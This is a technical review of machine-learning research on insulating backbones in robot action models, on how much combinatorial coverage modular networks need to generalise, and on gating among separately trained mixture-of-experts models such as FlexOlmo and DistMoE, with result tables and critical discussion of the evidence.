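### Frozen, joint and insulated training compared

Driess and colleagues tested several designs on real robots, with ten attempts per task. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar setting, put objects in it and close it. In another, it had to fold a shirt. The insulated model had the highest average score on both. The table gives Physical Intelligence's p-values for the difference between this model and each alternative. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

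| Alternative to the insulated model | Drawer task | Shirt folding |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, otherwise the same | 0.049 | 0.083 |
| π0-FAST, with discrete movement tokens only | 0.030 | 0.782 |
| π0, with an action expert and robot data only | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| Frozen backbone | <0.001 | 0.001 |

Performance was 0% with a frozen backbone, which Driess and colleagues attribute to features that were insufficient for robot control. There is also strong evidence that the insulated model beat π0, but π0 lacked both the movement tokens and the non-robot data. Only the comparison with joint training isolates the effect of the stop-gradient, and its p-values are close to 0.05, which is weak evidence in a table of eight comparisons.

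Instruction following depended on the task and the training data. Jointly trained models had difficulty with instructions in the drawer task but did well at clearing a table. When Driess and colleagues trained models on many kinds of robot without the non-robot data, instruction following suffered most under joint training. With that data, jointly trained models could follow instructions well even without a stop-gradient. The data also helped most with unfamiliar objects, and the stop-gradient helped significantly when the data was absent.

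π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Training on both kinds of movement output increases the computational cost by about 20%, so the net saving is large. The discrete tokens are probably responsible for most of it, because π0-FAST, which has the tokens but no action expert, learned just as quickly.

Driess and colleagues acknowledge that instruction following was still far from perfect, probably because of correlations in the training data. In the workshops example, too, the stop-gradient protected the instruction signal but did not make the action expert use it.

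### A comparison that favours joint training

*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the X Square Robot team, reports the opposite result. The team started with a vision-language model and a new action expert, and trained them for 70,000 steps with each of four recipes, all of which included non-robot data. They then tested the resulting models on five real-robot tasks and measured task progress, which gives credit for partly completed tasks.

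| Recipe | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Joint training with discrete movement tokens | 57.0% |
| Stop-gradient first, then joint training | 49.6% |
| Joint training without discrete movement tokens | 36.6% |
| Stop-gradient with discrete movement tokens | 31.9% |

The stop-gradient recipe had the lowest score on every task. Its action expert also ended with a higher training loss than the best recipe's, which suggests that the backbone's features were less suitable for precise movement. But after the early part of joint training, the action expert's gradients made up only about 5% of the backbone's updates, so it is puzzling that blocking them could lower performance by 25 percentage points.

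The experiment did not directly test whether the stop-gradient preserved instruction following. All four models scored similarly on questions about images, but a backbone can retain its language ability even when the action expert doesn't use the instruction. Another comparison in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* suggests that the choice of task matters. After fine-tuning, the team's finished model scored 61.1% on ten manipulation tasks, compared with 35.0% for π0.5, which the team describes as using a stop-gradient. On five tasks that required reasoning, the models scored 59.3% and 58.9%, respectively. They also differ in their data and architecture, so these results don't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient.

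Joint training also left the finished model 15.0 points worse than the original backbone on a test of general questions about photographs, though 21.8 points better at locating objects in robot images. In pilot runs, training the backbone to predict movement tokens damaged its image understanding when the training data contained too few questions about robot scenes. A stop-gradient would not prevent this, because these gradients come from the backbone's own loss.

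Filtering the gradients is a possible compromise. *The seam debate*, a page of notes on robot-learning papers, describes a method called AEGIS that removes only the part of the action expert's gradient that would push the backbone's features further from their pretrained state. According to the notes, AEGIS was tested only on image questions and training loss, not on robot tasks.

### Pretraining the action expert first

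*APT* attributes the problem to the action expert's random initialisation and proposes training in two stages. First, the action expert learns to predict movements from images, without the instructions, while the backbone stays frozen. Then new layers give it access to the instructions, and it continues to train, either alone or together with the backbone.

The first stage deliberately teaches the action expert to rely on images alone. *APT* argues that this helps because the action expert can then lower its loss further only by using the instruction. But by the bound in *APT*, this incentive disappears when the image determines the instruction. That is the case in the two workshops, so pretraining the action expert would not remove the spurious link there.

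*APT* tested four versions on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up a named object and put it in a named container. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Action expert at the start | Gradients into the backbone | Known objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Allowed | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Random | Blocked | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
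| Pretrained | Blocked | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Pretrained | Allowed | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Pretraining the action expert raised the average from 61% to 83% with gradients allowed, and from 57% to 80.5% with gradients blocked. Blocking gradients had no consistent benefit. Some of the gain from pretraining could come from extra training, since the first stage adds 100,000 steps. *APT* also tested the method on other designs, and the method helped less with one similar to π0, in which the action expert uses the backbone's features directly in every layer.

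This task tests generalisation to new objects more than resistance to a spurious correlation. Each scene contained four objects, and the target was chosen at random, so the initial image left at least two bits of uncertainty about the instruction. A policy that ignored the instruction would often have chosen the wrong object in training. Even the randomly initialised action expert reached 88% on known objects, so random initialisation does not make a robot ignore instructions when ignoring them leads to errors on the training data.

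*APT* also used LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO benchmark that is closer to a test for spurious links. In one set of tests, the instruction names a different object from the one the robot was trained to move in that scene. π0.5 had an average success rate of 0.75%. The version with a pretrained action expert averaged 18% with gradients blocked and 27.75% with gradients allowed, a large improvement, but the robot still failed in most trials.

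The advantage over π0.5 also held on a real robot arm, where the pretrained version succeeded in 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials, compared with 63 for π0.5. However, the models had different backbones and represented movements differently, so pretraining the action expert may not account for the whole difference. The SmolVLA experiments of Gerigk and colleagues also support pretraining the action expert, but their results for π0.5 show that pretraining does not always protect a model.

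### Why the findings differ

The studies use the stop-gradient under different conditions. *APT* describes no separate loss for the backbone, so the stop-gradient appears to leave the backbone frozen.

| Study | Backbone's own loss | Non-robot data | Action expert at the start | Stop-gradient compared with joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driess and colleagues | Movement tokens and text | Yes | Random | Better on two tasks, with weak statistical support |
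| *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* | Movement tokens and text | Yes | Random | 31.9% and 57.0% task progress |
| *APT* | None described | No | Random | 57% and 61% success |
| *APT* | None described | No | Pretrained | 80.5% and 83% success |

Whether a backbone needs its own robot-related loss seems to depend on the model and the task. A frozen backbone failed completely for Driess and colleagues, but *APT* still reached 90% success on known objects with the gradients blocked. *APT* used a newer backbone and a simple pick-and-place task, whereas folding shirts or opening drawers may require features that pretraining on images and text does not provide.

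Non-robot data can reduce the need for a stop-gradient. Driess and colleagues found that it helped joint training preserve instruction following. The X Square Robot team included non-robot data in all four recipes it compared, so joint training may have done little damage in that comparison, while the stop-gradient still prevented the action expert's gradients from adapting the backbone.

This does not explain why the stop-gradient did so much worse in that comparison than in the one by Driess and colleagues. Both Driess and colleagues and the X Square Robot team started with a vision-language model that had no robot training, although *The seam debate* suggests the results differed because Driess and colleagues insulated a backbone that had already learned robot actions. Other possible causes include the tasks, the method of turning movements into tokens, and the length of training. The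 X Square Robot team's action expert learned more slowly under the stop-gradient, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

The test may matter even more than the recipe. *APT* reports that π0 averaged 94.2% on the standard LIBERO tasks but 0% on the modified ones. As with the stitched networks, high joint accuracy did not show which cues the system relied on. A better comparison of recipes would use the same data and models, and test the robot on pairings of instruction and scene left out of training. It would also record separately whether the robot attempted the right task and whether it completed it, because a stop-gradient could improve the first result but worsen the second.

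## How many combinations the training data must cover

Testing a system on pairings left out of training is fair only if the system could have worked them out from the remaining data. A team whose modules can form 48 pairs wants to know how many pairs the joint data must include, and whether a modular design lowers that number.

Most experiments on how many combinations the training data must cover train the modules jointly, from random starting values. Their findings about which combinations are needed should largely apply to separately trained modules too, because they concern the joint data. Their success rates apply less well, because modules that train together can adapt to each other. This helps the modules fit the training combinations but can also make them depend on those combinations. A frozen module can't adapt this way, although the part that connects it to other modules still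 can.

### Questions about pairs of letters

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced SQOOP, a test in which a network answers yes-or-no questions about images. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the training questions, each object is named first with only k different partners, and the test questions pair it with the remaining ones.

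Every training set has a million examples, so a smaller k means fewer combinations but more images of each. With k = 1, a network trains on 144 questions with about 7,000 images each. The first word then determines the second. If D's only partner is G, a network can learn a spurious link between them, looking for G whenever the question mentions D and ignoring the second word.

The table compares two networks. MAC is a general-purpose design that attends to the question's words over 12 steps. The other network is a tree of three modules, described below, that learns which words each module should use. Guessing would give 50%.

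| Partners per object | Share of all questions in training | MAC | Tree with learned word assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 86.3% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 18 | 51.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

FiLM, another general-purpose network, scored 65.3% with one partner. Both FiLM and MAC exceeded 99% when training included every question. A tree with one word assigned to each module in advance was nearly perfect at every level, even with one partner.

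The averages hide large differences between runs. With two partners, nine of ten runs of the learned tree were almost perfect and the tenth was wrong 26% of the time. MAC succeeded in only one of ten runs on the same data. With one partner, three of its 15 runs reached about 99.5%. Training was therefore more likely to find a general solution with more coverage, but some runs found one with very little.

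### Why a tree succeeded and a chain failed

In the tree, the two object modules each receive the image, and the relation module receives both their outputs. Bahdanau and colleagues also arranged the same kind of modules in a chain, where the first object's module receives the image, the second object's module receives the first module's output, and the relation module receives the second module's output. When trained with one partner, the chain did little better than guessing. It still failed with 18 partners, although it had no difficulty when training included all the questions. Five chains trained with one partner hardly agreed on the test questions.

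A likely reason is that later modules in the chain never receive the image, so the module for D has to pass on the positions of both D and the second object. If D appears only with G in training, its module can discard the positions of all other objects without raising the training loss. The module for G trains only on the outputs of the few modules that come before it. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave every module in the chain direct access to the image, the chain did about as well as MAC and FiLM. In the tree, no object module receives another's output, so nothing in its input could tie it to a particular partner's module.

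Many systems built from separately trained modules are chains, including the one formed by the distance estimator and braking model. The joint data for a chain needs to vary which modules come before which others.

Training did not reliably find the better layout. Bahdanau and colleagues let a network adjust the probability of using the tree instead of the chain, and tried two designs for the modules. With one partner and a starting probability of 10%, both designs stayed with the chain and got 32% and 48% of test questions wrong. Starting from 50%, one design settled on the tree, while the other's probability of using the tree ended at 56%. With 18 partners, the second design settled on the tree too. Either layout can fit the training questions, so when coverage is low, switching to the tree does little to reduce the training loss.

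The modular design reduced the number of questions the tree needed, but the tree also relied on varied images, which k does not measure. In the original SQOOP images, D could appear beside any other object, even if no training question compared them. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) used a version in which each image contained only the two objects in the question, and each object appeared with only one other. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 84% for a tree whose modules shared most of their weights, and from 99.96% to 88.5% for one with separate weights for each word.

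### How finely to divide a system

D'Amario and colleagues then asked how specialised modules should be. They varied the colour, size and brightness of handwritten digits, which gave 450 combinations (10 digits × 5 colours × 3 sizes × 3 brightness levels). They trained networks on different shares of these combinations, always with 210,000 examples, and tested them on combinations not used in training.

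One design used the same module for every question. Another had one module for each group of related questions, such as all questions about colour, and a third had a separate module for each value, such as red. The design with one module per group was the most accurate on new combinations, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. Using one module per group helped most in the image encoder, the first part of the network, where designers had usually used a single module. Dividing only the final classifier did not help. All the designs scored close to 100% on new images of known combinations, so the difference would not have shown up in an ordinary test.

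D'Amario and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is that an encoder for colour has to work for questions about all five colours, so a coincidence that helps to detect red is less useful to it than to an encoder for red alone. A shortage of examples for each specialised module is an unlikely cause, because training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new combinations in the two tasks they checked. However, they ran each larger experiment only once.

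The benefit was smaller on more realistic images. In CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of computer-generated scenes, cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Using a separate image encoder for each group of questions raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2% to 77.3% but lowered it on the familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy at naming shapes rose from 40% to 52%, while accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same shape fell from 89% to 79%. All these networks received the correct sequence of steps for each question, but a system in use would have to work out the sequence itself.

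### Which combinations are enough

If modules combine in a simple way, we can calculate which combinations the training data must include. Suppose a robot has three interchangeable grippers and handles three objects, and the right motor setting for each pair is the sum of one number for the gripper and one for the object. An engineer has measured five of the nine settings.

| | Cup | Bottle | Bowl |
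|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper A | 3 | 6 | ? |
| Gripper B | ? | 8 | 10 |
| Gripper C | ? | ? | 11 |

With gripper B, the bowl needs 2 more than the bottle, so with gripper A it needs 6 + 2 = 8. The other three settings follow the same way.

Suppose the engineer has instead measured grippers A and B with the cup and the bottle, and gripper C only with the bowl. This is also five measurements, and every gripper and object occurs in at least one. But the setting of 11 for gripper C and the bowl could be 4 for the gripper plus 7 for the bowl, or 9 plus 2. If the cup's number is 2, the setting for gripper C with the cup would be 6 in the first case and 11 in the second, and repeating the five measurements would not show which is correct.

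The data must therefore include every module and be connected, meaning that a chain of pairs in the data links any module to any other. For m modules of one kind and n of another, m + n − 1 pairs are enough if they are connected. A service with twelve languages and four subjects would need 15 of its 48 pairs.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) set similar requirements in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, which they call compositional and connected support. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024) write in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* that each task's parameters in Schug and colleagues' setting are a linear combination of the parameters of shared modules, and that Schug and colleagues' method provably generalises to new combinations. Pfeiffer and colleagues' survey of modular systems describes this type of network as a hypernetwork, a small network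 that generates the weights of another. In the survey's notation, the generated weights are φ = Wα, where each column of W is a module and α contains the mixing weights.

If the mixing weights are known, a learner can find the modules by solving linear equations. Three tasks that use modules 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3 are enough to identify all three modules. For example, adding the parameters for the 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 tasks and subtracting those for the 2 + 3 task gives twice module 1. Tasks that use only 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 leave all four modules undetermined, however much data there is for each task. The problem is harder if the learner must also infer the mixing weights.

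Proofs of this kind require limits on what a network can learn. Ahuja and Mansouri report that earlier proofs covered functions that add up a contribution from each part, or more general functions if the learner already knew how the parts combine. Their own theorems do not require this knowledge, but they limit the network's capacity and assume unlimited data from the training distribution.

Multiplication illustrates the goal of handling new combinations of familiar numbers. A network trains on pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 that lie within a diamond covering half the square of possible pairs, and must then multiply pairs from the corners outside the diamond. Each number in those pairs also appears in the training data, but with different partners. An unrestricted network could fit the training data perfectly and still be wrong in every corner.

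*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) examines a network with the right restriction built in, as two inputs pass through separate blocks before the network combines them. For a bell-shaped target function, the blocks should learn quadratic functions, and they did, apart from a shift and a rescaling. The paper attributes the network's generalisation to this. The shift resembles the ambiguity between 4 + 7 and 9 + 2, and it is harmless if the combining part compensates for it in the same way everywhere.

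Connected data is not enough if the modules interact in more complex ways. The training data for the medical translation adapters was connected, since all twelve languages occurred with web text and four also occurred with medical text, but the adapters still made most translations into the other languages worse. This would not have happened in a system that could only add a language effect to a subject effect.

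### When linear modules specialise

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2024) analyses what happens when a general solution and memorisation both fit the data. In its simplest example, an object is large or small, square or circular, and red or blue, which gives eight objects. The network receives these three features, coded as +1 or −1, and an identity signal, a set of inputs in which each object turns on a single input of its own. It has to output one or more of the features and something unique to each object, such as a memorised sequence of actions.

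To output the colour, the network could use the colour input or remember the colour that goes with each identity. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided linear network trained by gradient descent always does some of both. The size of the effect depends on coverage. Suppose the data contains k copies of the identity signal and a balanced set of N objects. Gradient descent from weights near zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights, in which the identity signal supplies this share of the colour output:

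k / (N + k)

With three copies, the share is 43% for four objects, 27% for all eight and 0.3% for a balanced set of 1,024. An object with an unfamiliar identity gets no contribution from that signal, so after training on four objects its colour output would be 0.57 instead of 1, which still has the right sign. Jarvis and colleagues proved that the dependence never disappears completely, but in this example wide coverage makes it negligible.

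Modules removed the dependence only when the division was perfect, which required the colour module to receive only the three features. Giving each kind of output its own module was not enough, because the colour module still received the identity signal.

A perfectly divided network also needs less data. It has to train on all eight objects to memorise something about each one, but a linear module can learn the rule for the features from three objects that provide independent information. The eight objects form four pairs of opposites, such as the large red square and the small blue circle, and the opposite of an object already in the training data adds nothing new for a linear module. Three objects are therefore enough if they come from three different pairs, which is true of 32 of the 56 possible choices, or 57%. Four objects are enough in 64 of 70 cases, or 91%.

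Jarvis and colleagues found the same pattern in a non-linear network that read three handwritten digits. The network identified each digit separately and also classified the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. Its answers for the individual digits generalised well when each task had its own layers, but worse when the tasks shared layers, even though the shared layers had twice as many filters.

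Separately trained modules can have this kind of division, but pretrained ones often don't. If a vision vector encodes the camera position as well as the objects, the next module receives information it shouldn't. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for recognising red that trains on many pictures with a Ferrari logo. It may come to depend on the logo and then do badly at finding a red ball.

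### Large savings in theory, poor specialisation in practice

A truly modular task should need far fewer training examples than there are input combinations. Suppose an output depends on six inputs with ten possible values each. There are a million combinations, but if the output is a sum of six functions of one input each, a connected set of 6 × 9 + 1 = 55 combinations determines the output for all of them.

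Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result of this kind in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. In their mathematical model, the number of training examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the input varies, while the number a modular network needs stays constant.

The proof assumes that the task is a sum of modules, each depending on only a few directions in the input, and that the network has the same form. It also treats networks as linear in their parameters. The result holds only when the data contains more values to fit than the network has parameters. With less data, the modular network's expected loss still grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Each module also has to learn which directions to use, which requires more parameters when the input has more dimensions.

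In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) got a less encouraging result. They generated data from between 2 and 32 rules, each combining the inputs differently, and gave modular networks as many modules as there were rules. The input always included the number of the rule that applied. They trained about 20,000 models. Some had no modules, some learned which modules to use, and some used a fixed module for each rule.

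The fixed assignment usually worked best, especially with many rules. Networks that learned the assignment were often only slightly better than those without modules. Some of their modules were never used while others handled several rules, and this worsened as the number of rules increased. Choosing the module from the rule number alone helped but did not solve the problem.

These findings are compatible because Boopathy and colleagues' theorem concerns how much data a network with the right structure needs, while Mittal and colleagues tested whether training produces that structure. Mittal and colleagues used unlimited data, with new examples at every step, so their experiments could not measure a saving in examples, which is the main benefit in the theorem. The experiments do show that a lack of examples did not cause the poor specialisation. Their tests under changed conditions used larger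 input values or longer sequences, not new combinations of rules, so these tests provide only indirect evidence about spurious links.

Boopathy and colleagues encountered the same training problem. On a task that involved adding sine waves, an ordinary modular network needed more examples than an undivided one. They therefore developed a method for choosing each module's input directions before the main training. It looks for directions that let the network fit the data with small weights, on the assumption that the wrong directions would require larger ones. With this method, modular networks outperformed both alternatives and could classify unseen combinations of images. But the number of examples needed for the sine-wave task still increased with the number of dimensions. In a non-linear version, the method's average loss was 0.39, compared with 0.56 for ordinary modular training, but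 the difference is uncertain because the standard errors were 0.10 and 0.14.

Training modules separately avoids part of this problem because the engineer decides in advance what each module should do, as in Mittal and colleagues' fixed assignment. For example, an engineer might train one module on French and another on Czech. But the modules may still not separate language from everything else in their data.

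### More examples or more combinations

The clearest comparisons change either the number of examples or the number of combinations and hold the other constant. On SQOOP, pairing each object with more partners improved accuracy when the number of examples was fixed, while more examples of the same combinations did not help D'Amario and colleagues' networks. For small networks on synthetic tasks, the number of combinations mattered more than the number of examples.

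A network can learn each part well and still fail on new combinations. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trained a hypernetwork on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles in which a row of coloured cells has to be transformed according to a few examples. The test included pairs of transformations, such as mirroring a row and then filling it in, that the network had seen separately in training but never together. Almost none of its answers on these pairs were exactly correct. Telling the network which task it was facing improved its results on familiar tasks but worsened them on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that it used the task's identity as a shortcut.

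The network's design may partly cause such failures. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions made of reusable parts only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Outside that range, it finds fragmented solutions without any obvious sign of failure. This extends the finding about trees and chains, because it means that a network with an unsuitable design can fail to benefit from good coverage.

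Larger models do not necessarily remove the need for combined examples. Even in a 70-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' LoRAs could not reliably combine separate facts until their training data included worked examples of similar combinations. A team that cannot cover every pair of modules may therefore get better results from some examples of many pairs than from more data on a few pairs.

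## Gates that choose among separately trained experts

A gate can avoid many poor combinations of modules by picking only the experts that suit an input. But it may also learn a spurious correlation, choosing an expert based on a superficial feature of that expert's training data. It can then choose badly when input from an unfamiliar domain has that feature or input from a familiar domain lacks it.

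### How a mixture of experts works

In a language model, a mixture of experts usually replaces the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Several such networks sit side by side as experts, and all of them share the attention layers. The gate holds one vector r_i for each expert. For a token with internal vector x, expert i gets the score r_i·x. The gate selects the k experts with the highest scores, and the output is

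y = Σ α_i M_i(x)

where M_i(x) is the output of expert i and softmax turns the scores into the weights α_i.

Suppose a public expert scores 1, a maths expert 2 and a news expert −1. With k = 2, only the maths and public experts run, and softmax over their scores gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs were the single numbers 10 and 4, the layer would output 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4 ≈ 8.4.

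When experts and gate train jointly, softmax compares every score with every other, so the scores end up on one scale. Separately trained scores share no scale, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the owner of the maths data trains a maths expert beside the public one, and for some token the public expert scores 1 and the maths expert 2. The owner of the news data trains a news expert the same way, and for that token the public expert scores 5 and the news expert 3. Both rankings are sensible, with maths above public and public above news. But if someone copies the maths and news scores into one gate, news outscores maths by 3 to 2.

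Training the gate afterwards on data from every domain would fix the scale, but it brings back the problem of coverage. If all the maths in that data uses formal notation and all the news is plain prose, the gate can distinguish them by notation and may send a maths problem written in words to the news expert. Even a gate that always identified the domain correctly would sometimes choose the wrong expert, because an expert can be weak in its own domain or strong in a neighbouring one.

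### FlexOlmo

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines experts whose owners never share their data. It starts from a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Seven other datasets stand in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.

Each owner builds a model with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, then trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data. When Shi and colleagues instead continued training each expert without this constraint, the experts diverged too far to combine well. The hope is that new experts trained to work with the same frozen public expert will also work with each other.

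The owner also prepares r_i, one row of the future gate. It starts as the average of the vectors that an existing embedding model produces from 1,000 private documents. Training then adjusts r_i along with the expert, while the public expert's vector stays frozen at a value common to all owners. The same internal vector therefore could not produce the example's two public scores, 1 and 5. Merging the experts means stacking their vectors into a matrix, without further training.

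A common reference point does not tell the gate how two private experts compare. The maths owner's gate only ever chooses between the maths and public experts, so nothing in its training prevents a news report full of election results from scoring highly for maths. To reduce this risk, Shi and colleagues add a negative bias b_i, so that a private expert beats the public one only if

r_i·x + b_i > r_pub·x

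The gate then selects each expert for a smaller region around that expert's own data. In an optional last step, each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private ones, and the merged gate trains on those public documents. This gives the gate some joint data without releasing any private text.

The table gives average scores on 24 tasks for a smaller version with public, maths, code and educational experts.

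| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Maths expert alone | 42.5 |
| Separate models, output probabilities averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, gate assembled without joint training | 46.7 |
| Without the bias | 45.8 |
| Without the bias or the document vectors | 44.4 |
| Without training beside the frozen public expert | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo, gate tuned on similar public documents | 47.8 |
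| Joint training on all the data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The anchor mattered far more than the details of the gate. Removing the anchor lowered the maths score from 51.5 to 19.3, whereas tuning the gate added about one point to the average. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in making the experts compatible, at least when the test tasks resemble the training domains.

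With all eight experts, the model averaged 52.4 on a larger set of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The first average is 24% higher than the second, but the abstract reports an average improvement of 41%. Text from a given domain tended to activate that domain's expert, although the public expert was often active too and the choice of experts varied between layers.

### Changing the recipe for later training

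FlexOlmo's experts learn from large collections of text, but language models usually then go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that the FlexOlmo recipe fails at this stage. When they froze all shared layers, a tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of tool use, compared with 19.6 for a model without tool-use training. When they also trained the input embeddings and the output layer, it scored 46.4. Tool calls use special tokens that are new to the model, and the model can't learn embeddings for them while the embedding layer is frozen. In reinforcement learning on maths, the reward stayed flat while the shared layers were frozen.

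Morrison and colleagues therefore unfreeze the shared layers in stages. All shared layers stay frozen while an expert trains on large domain collections. The embeddings and output layer become trainable during supervised fine-tuning, and the remaining shared layers become trainable during reinforcement learning. Each expert then has its own version of the shared layers, and the merged model uses the average of these versions.

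This weakens the anchor, because every expert now works with attention layers it never trained with. Scores changed little in this case. The merged model scored 56.2 on maths and 49.9 on code, compared with 55.8 and 50.4 for the maths and code experts when each ran with only the anchor. Averaging whole models after the same training performed very badly, with an overall score of 6.5.

The gate trains last, with everything else frozen, on 5% of the fine-tuning data. This sample includes every domain, so owners have to share some data. The merged model scored 49.1 overall. A single model post-trained on all the domains scored 47.8, and one that also repeated the earlier domain training scored 50.5. Replacing an old code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed every other category by less than two points, so the other experts did not depend much on the old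 one. The merged model scored 38.7 on chat, below the initial model's 48.9.

Whether 5% of the data is enough depends on what the gate is supposed to do. The table shows the results when fewer of the five experts could run.

| Active experts | Overall | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 94.0 |

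With two active experts, the gate could have chosen the maths expert and the anchor, a pair that had scored 55.8 before merging. The actual score of 23.4 is no better than the initial model's 23.6, so the gate probably left out the maths expert much of the time. If the gate trained with all five experts running, its training did little to reward ranking them correctly. The result supports the claim that a small amount of joint data is enough to blend experts, but not to choose among them. Morrison and colleagues call for better routing, mainly to reduce the computation needed to run so many experts.

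### Putting the scores on one scale

Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DISTMOE*, apply the FlexOlmo recipe to models that answer questions about images, with five experts trained on five datasets. They argue that the private experts' scores are still not comparable, for two reasons. Each owner's gate trains only on private data, so it never learns when to give the public expert more weight. The experts' outputs can also differ in magnitude, so an expert with larger outputs has more influence at the same weight.

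The second point follows from a short calculation. The weights add up to 1, so with h_pub for the public expert's output and Δ_m for the difference between expert m's output and h_pub, the mixture is

y = h_pub + Σ α_m Δ_m

If a gate gives two experts the same weight of 0.3, but their differences have lengths of 1 and 5, they move the output by 0.3 and 1.5. The second expert has five times the effect of the first.

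DistMoE adds a second training stage in which each owner trains on private data and 19,000 public examples. The owner keeps the expert frozen, trains a small linear layer that adjusts the expert's output, and retrains the gate's vectors for both experts. An extra loss pushes the differences Δ_m towards the same bell-shaped distribution for every owner.

Retraining the public vector gives up the fixed reference point that FlexOlmo had. DistMoE at first averaged the owners' public vectors, which can distort their choices. In the earlier example, the average public score would be 3, which beats the maths expert's 2 even though the maths owner's gate preferred maths. Singha and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting each owner's public score from the private one:

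ℓ_m(x) = g_m(x) − g_pub,m(x) = log(α_m / α_pub)

The public expert's score becomes 0, the maths expert's 2 − 1 = 1, and the news expert's 3 − 5 = −2, which restores both owners' choices. In one model, this rule raised the score from 80.5 to 82.2 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. It lowered the score for reading text in images from 41.9 to 41.3.

Even when gate scores share a scale, the highest score may not identify the best expert. Suppose each owner's gate were a perfect classifier trained on equal amounts of private and public data. Then ℓ_m(x) would equal log(p_m(x)/p_pub(x)), where p_m and p_pub are the probabilities of x in the private and public data. Of two owners, the one whose data x resembles more would get the higher score, but that owner's expert may not give the better answer. Real gates are trained on prediction loss, which gives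 them some information about their expert's competence, but only relative to the public expert.

In one experiment, removing the expert trained on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in images, raised the score on the TextVQA test from 42.7 to 45.2. A gate that sends questions to the expert from the matching dataset would therefore have made the answers worse. Removing the expert trained on GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes, instead lowered the GQA score from 55.4 to 43.4.

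DistMoE's gains over FlexOlmo were mostly small. With the smaller of the two main language models, the GQA score rose from 54.3 to 55.4 and the TextVQA score from 41.7 to 42.7, in single training runs. With the larger one, POPE rose from 75.0 to 80.5. Tuning a merged FlexOlmo gate on 10,000 private examples from each owner beat DistMoE with the smaller model, scoring 56.7 on GQA and 45.2 on TextVQA. Joint data was thus more useful than calibration for owners willing to share it. Singha and colleagues also found that the extra loss did little to equalise the experts, since the relative spread in the size of their differences fell from 18% to about 1% even without it.

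### Training for the worst mixture of domains

A gate that trains on equal amounts of code and prose may do badly for a user who only writes code. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, train one gate to cope with any proportions. Each frozen expert π_k assigns a probability to a whole text x, and the gate combines them:

π_g(x) = Σ g(x,k) π_k(x)

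The gate has to keep the total probability of all texts at 1. If p_k is the distribution of texts in domain k, a mixture with proportions λ has the distribution p_λ = Σ λ_k p_k, and the objective is

min over g, max over λ: KL(p_λ ‖ π_g)

The KL divergence measures how much worse π_g predicts texts from p_λ than p_λ itself would. Training minimises this divergence for the mixture proportions λ that make it largest. The divergence is a convex function of λ, so its value for a mixture is never higher than its value for the worst single domain in that mixture. The training algorithm therefore repeatedly increases the weight of the domain on which the gate performs worst.

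Cortes and colleagues prove that a gate exists with a bound on its divergence for every λ. If expert k has a divergence of at most ε_k from its own domain, the bound is

KL(p_λ ‖ π_g) ≤ log Σ exp(ε_k) − H − JSD_λ

The term H is larger when it is harder to tell which expert a text came from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JSD_λ is larger when the domains in the mixture are more distinct.

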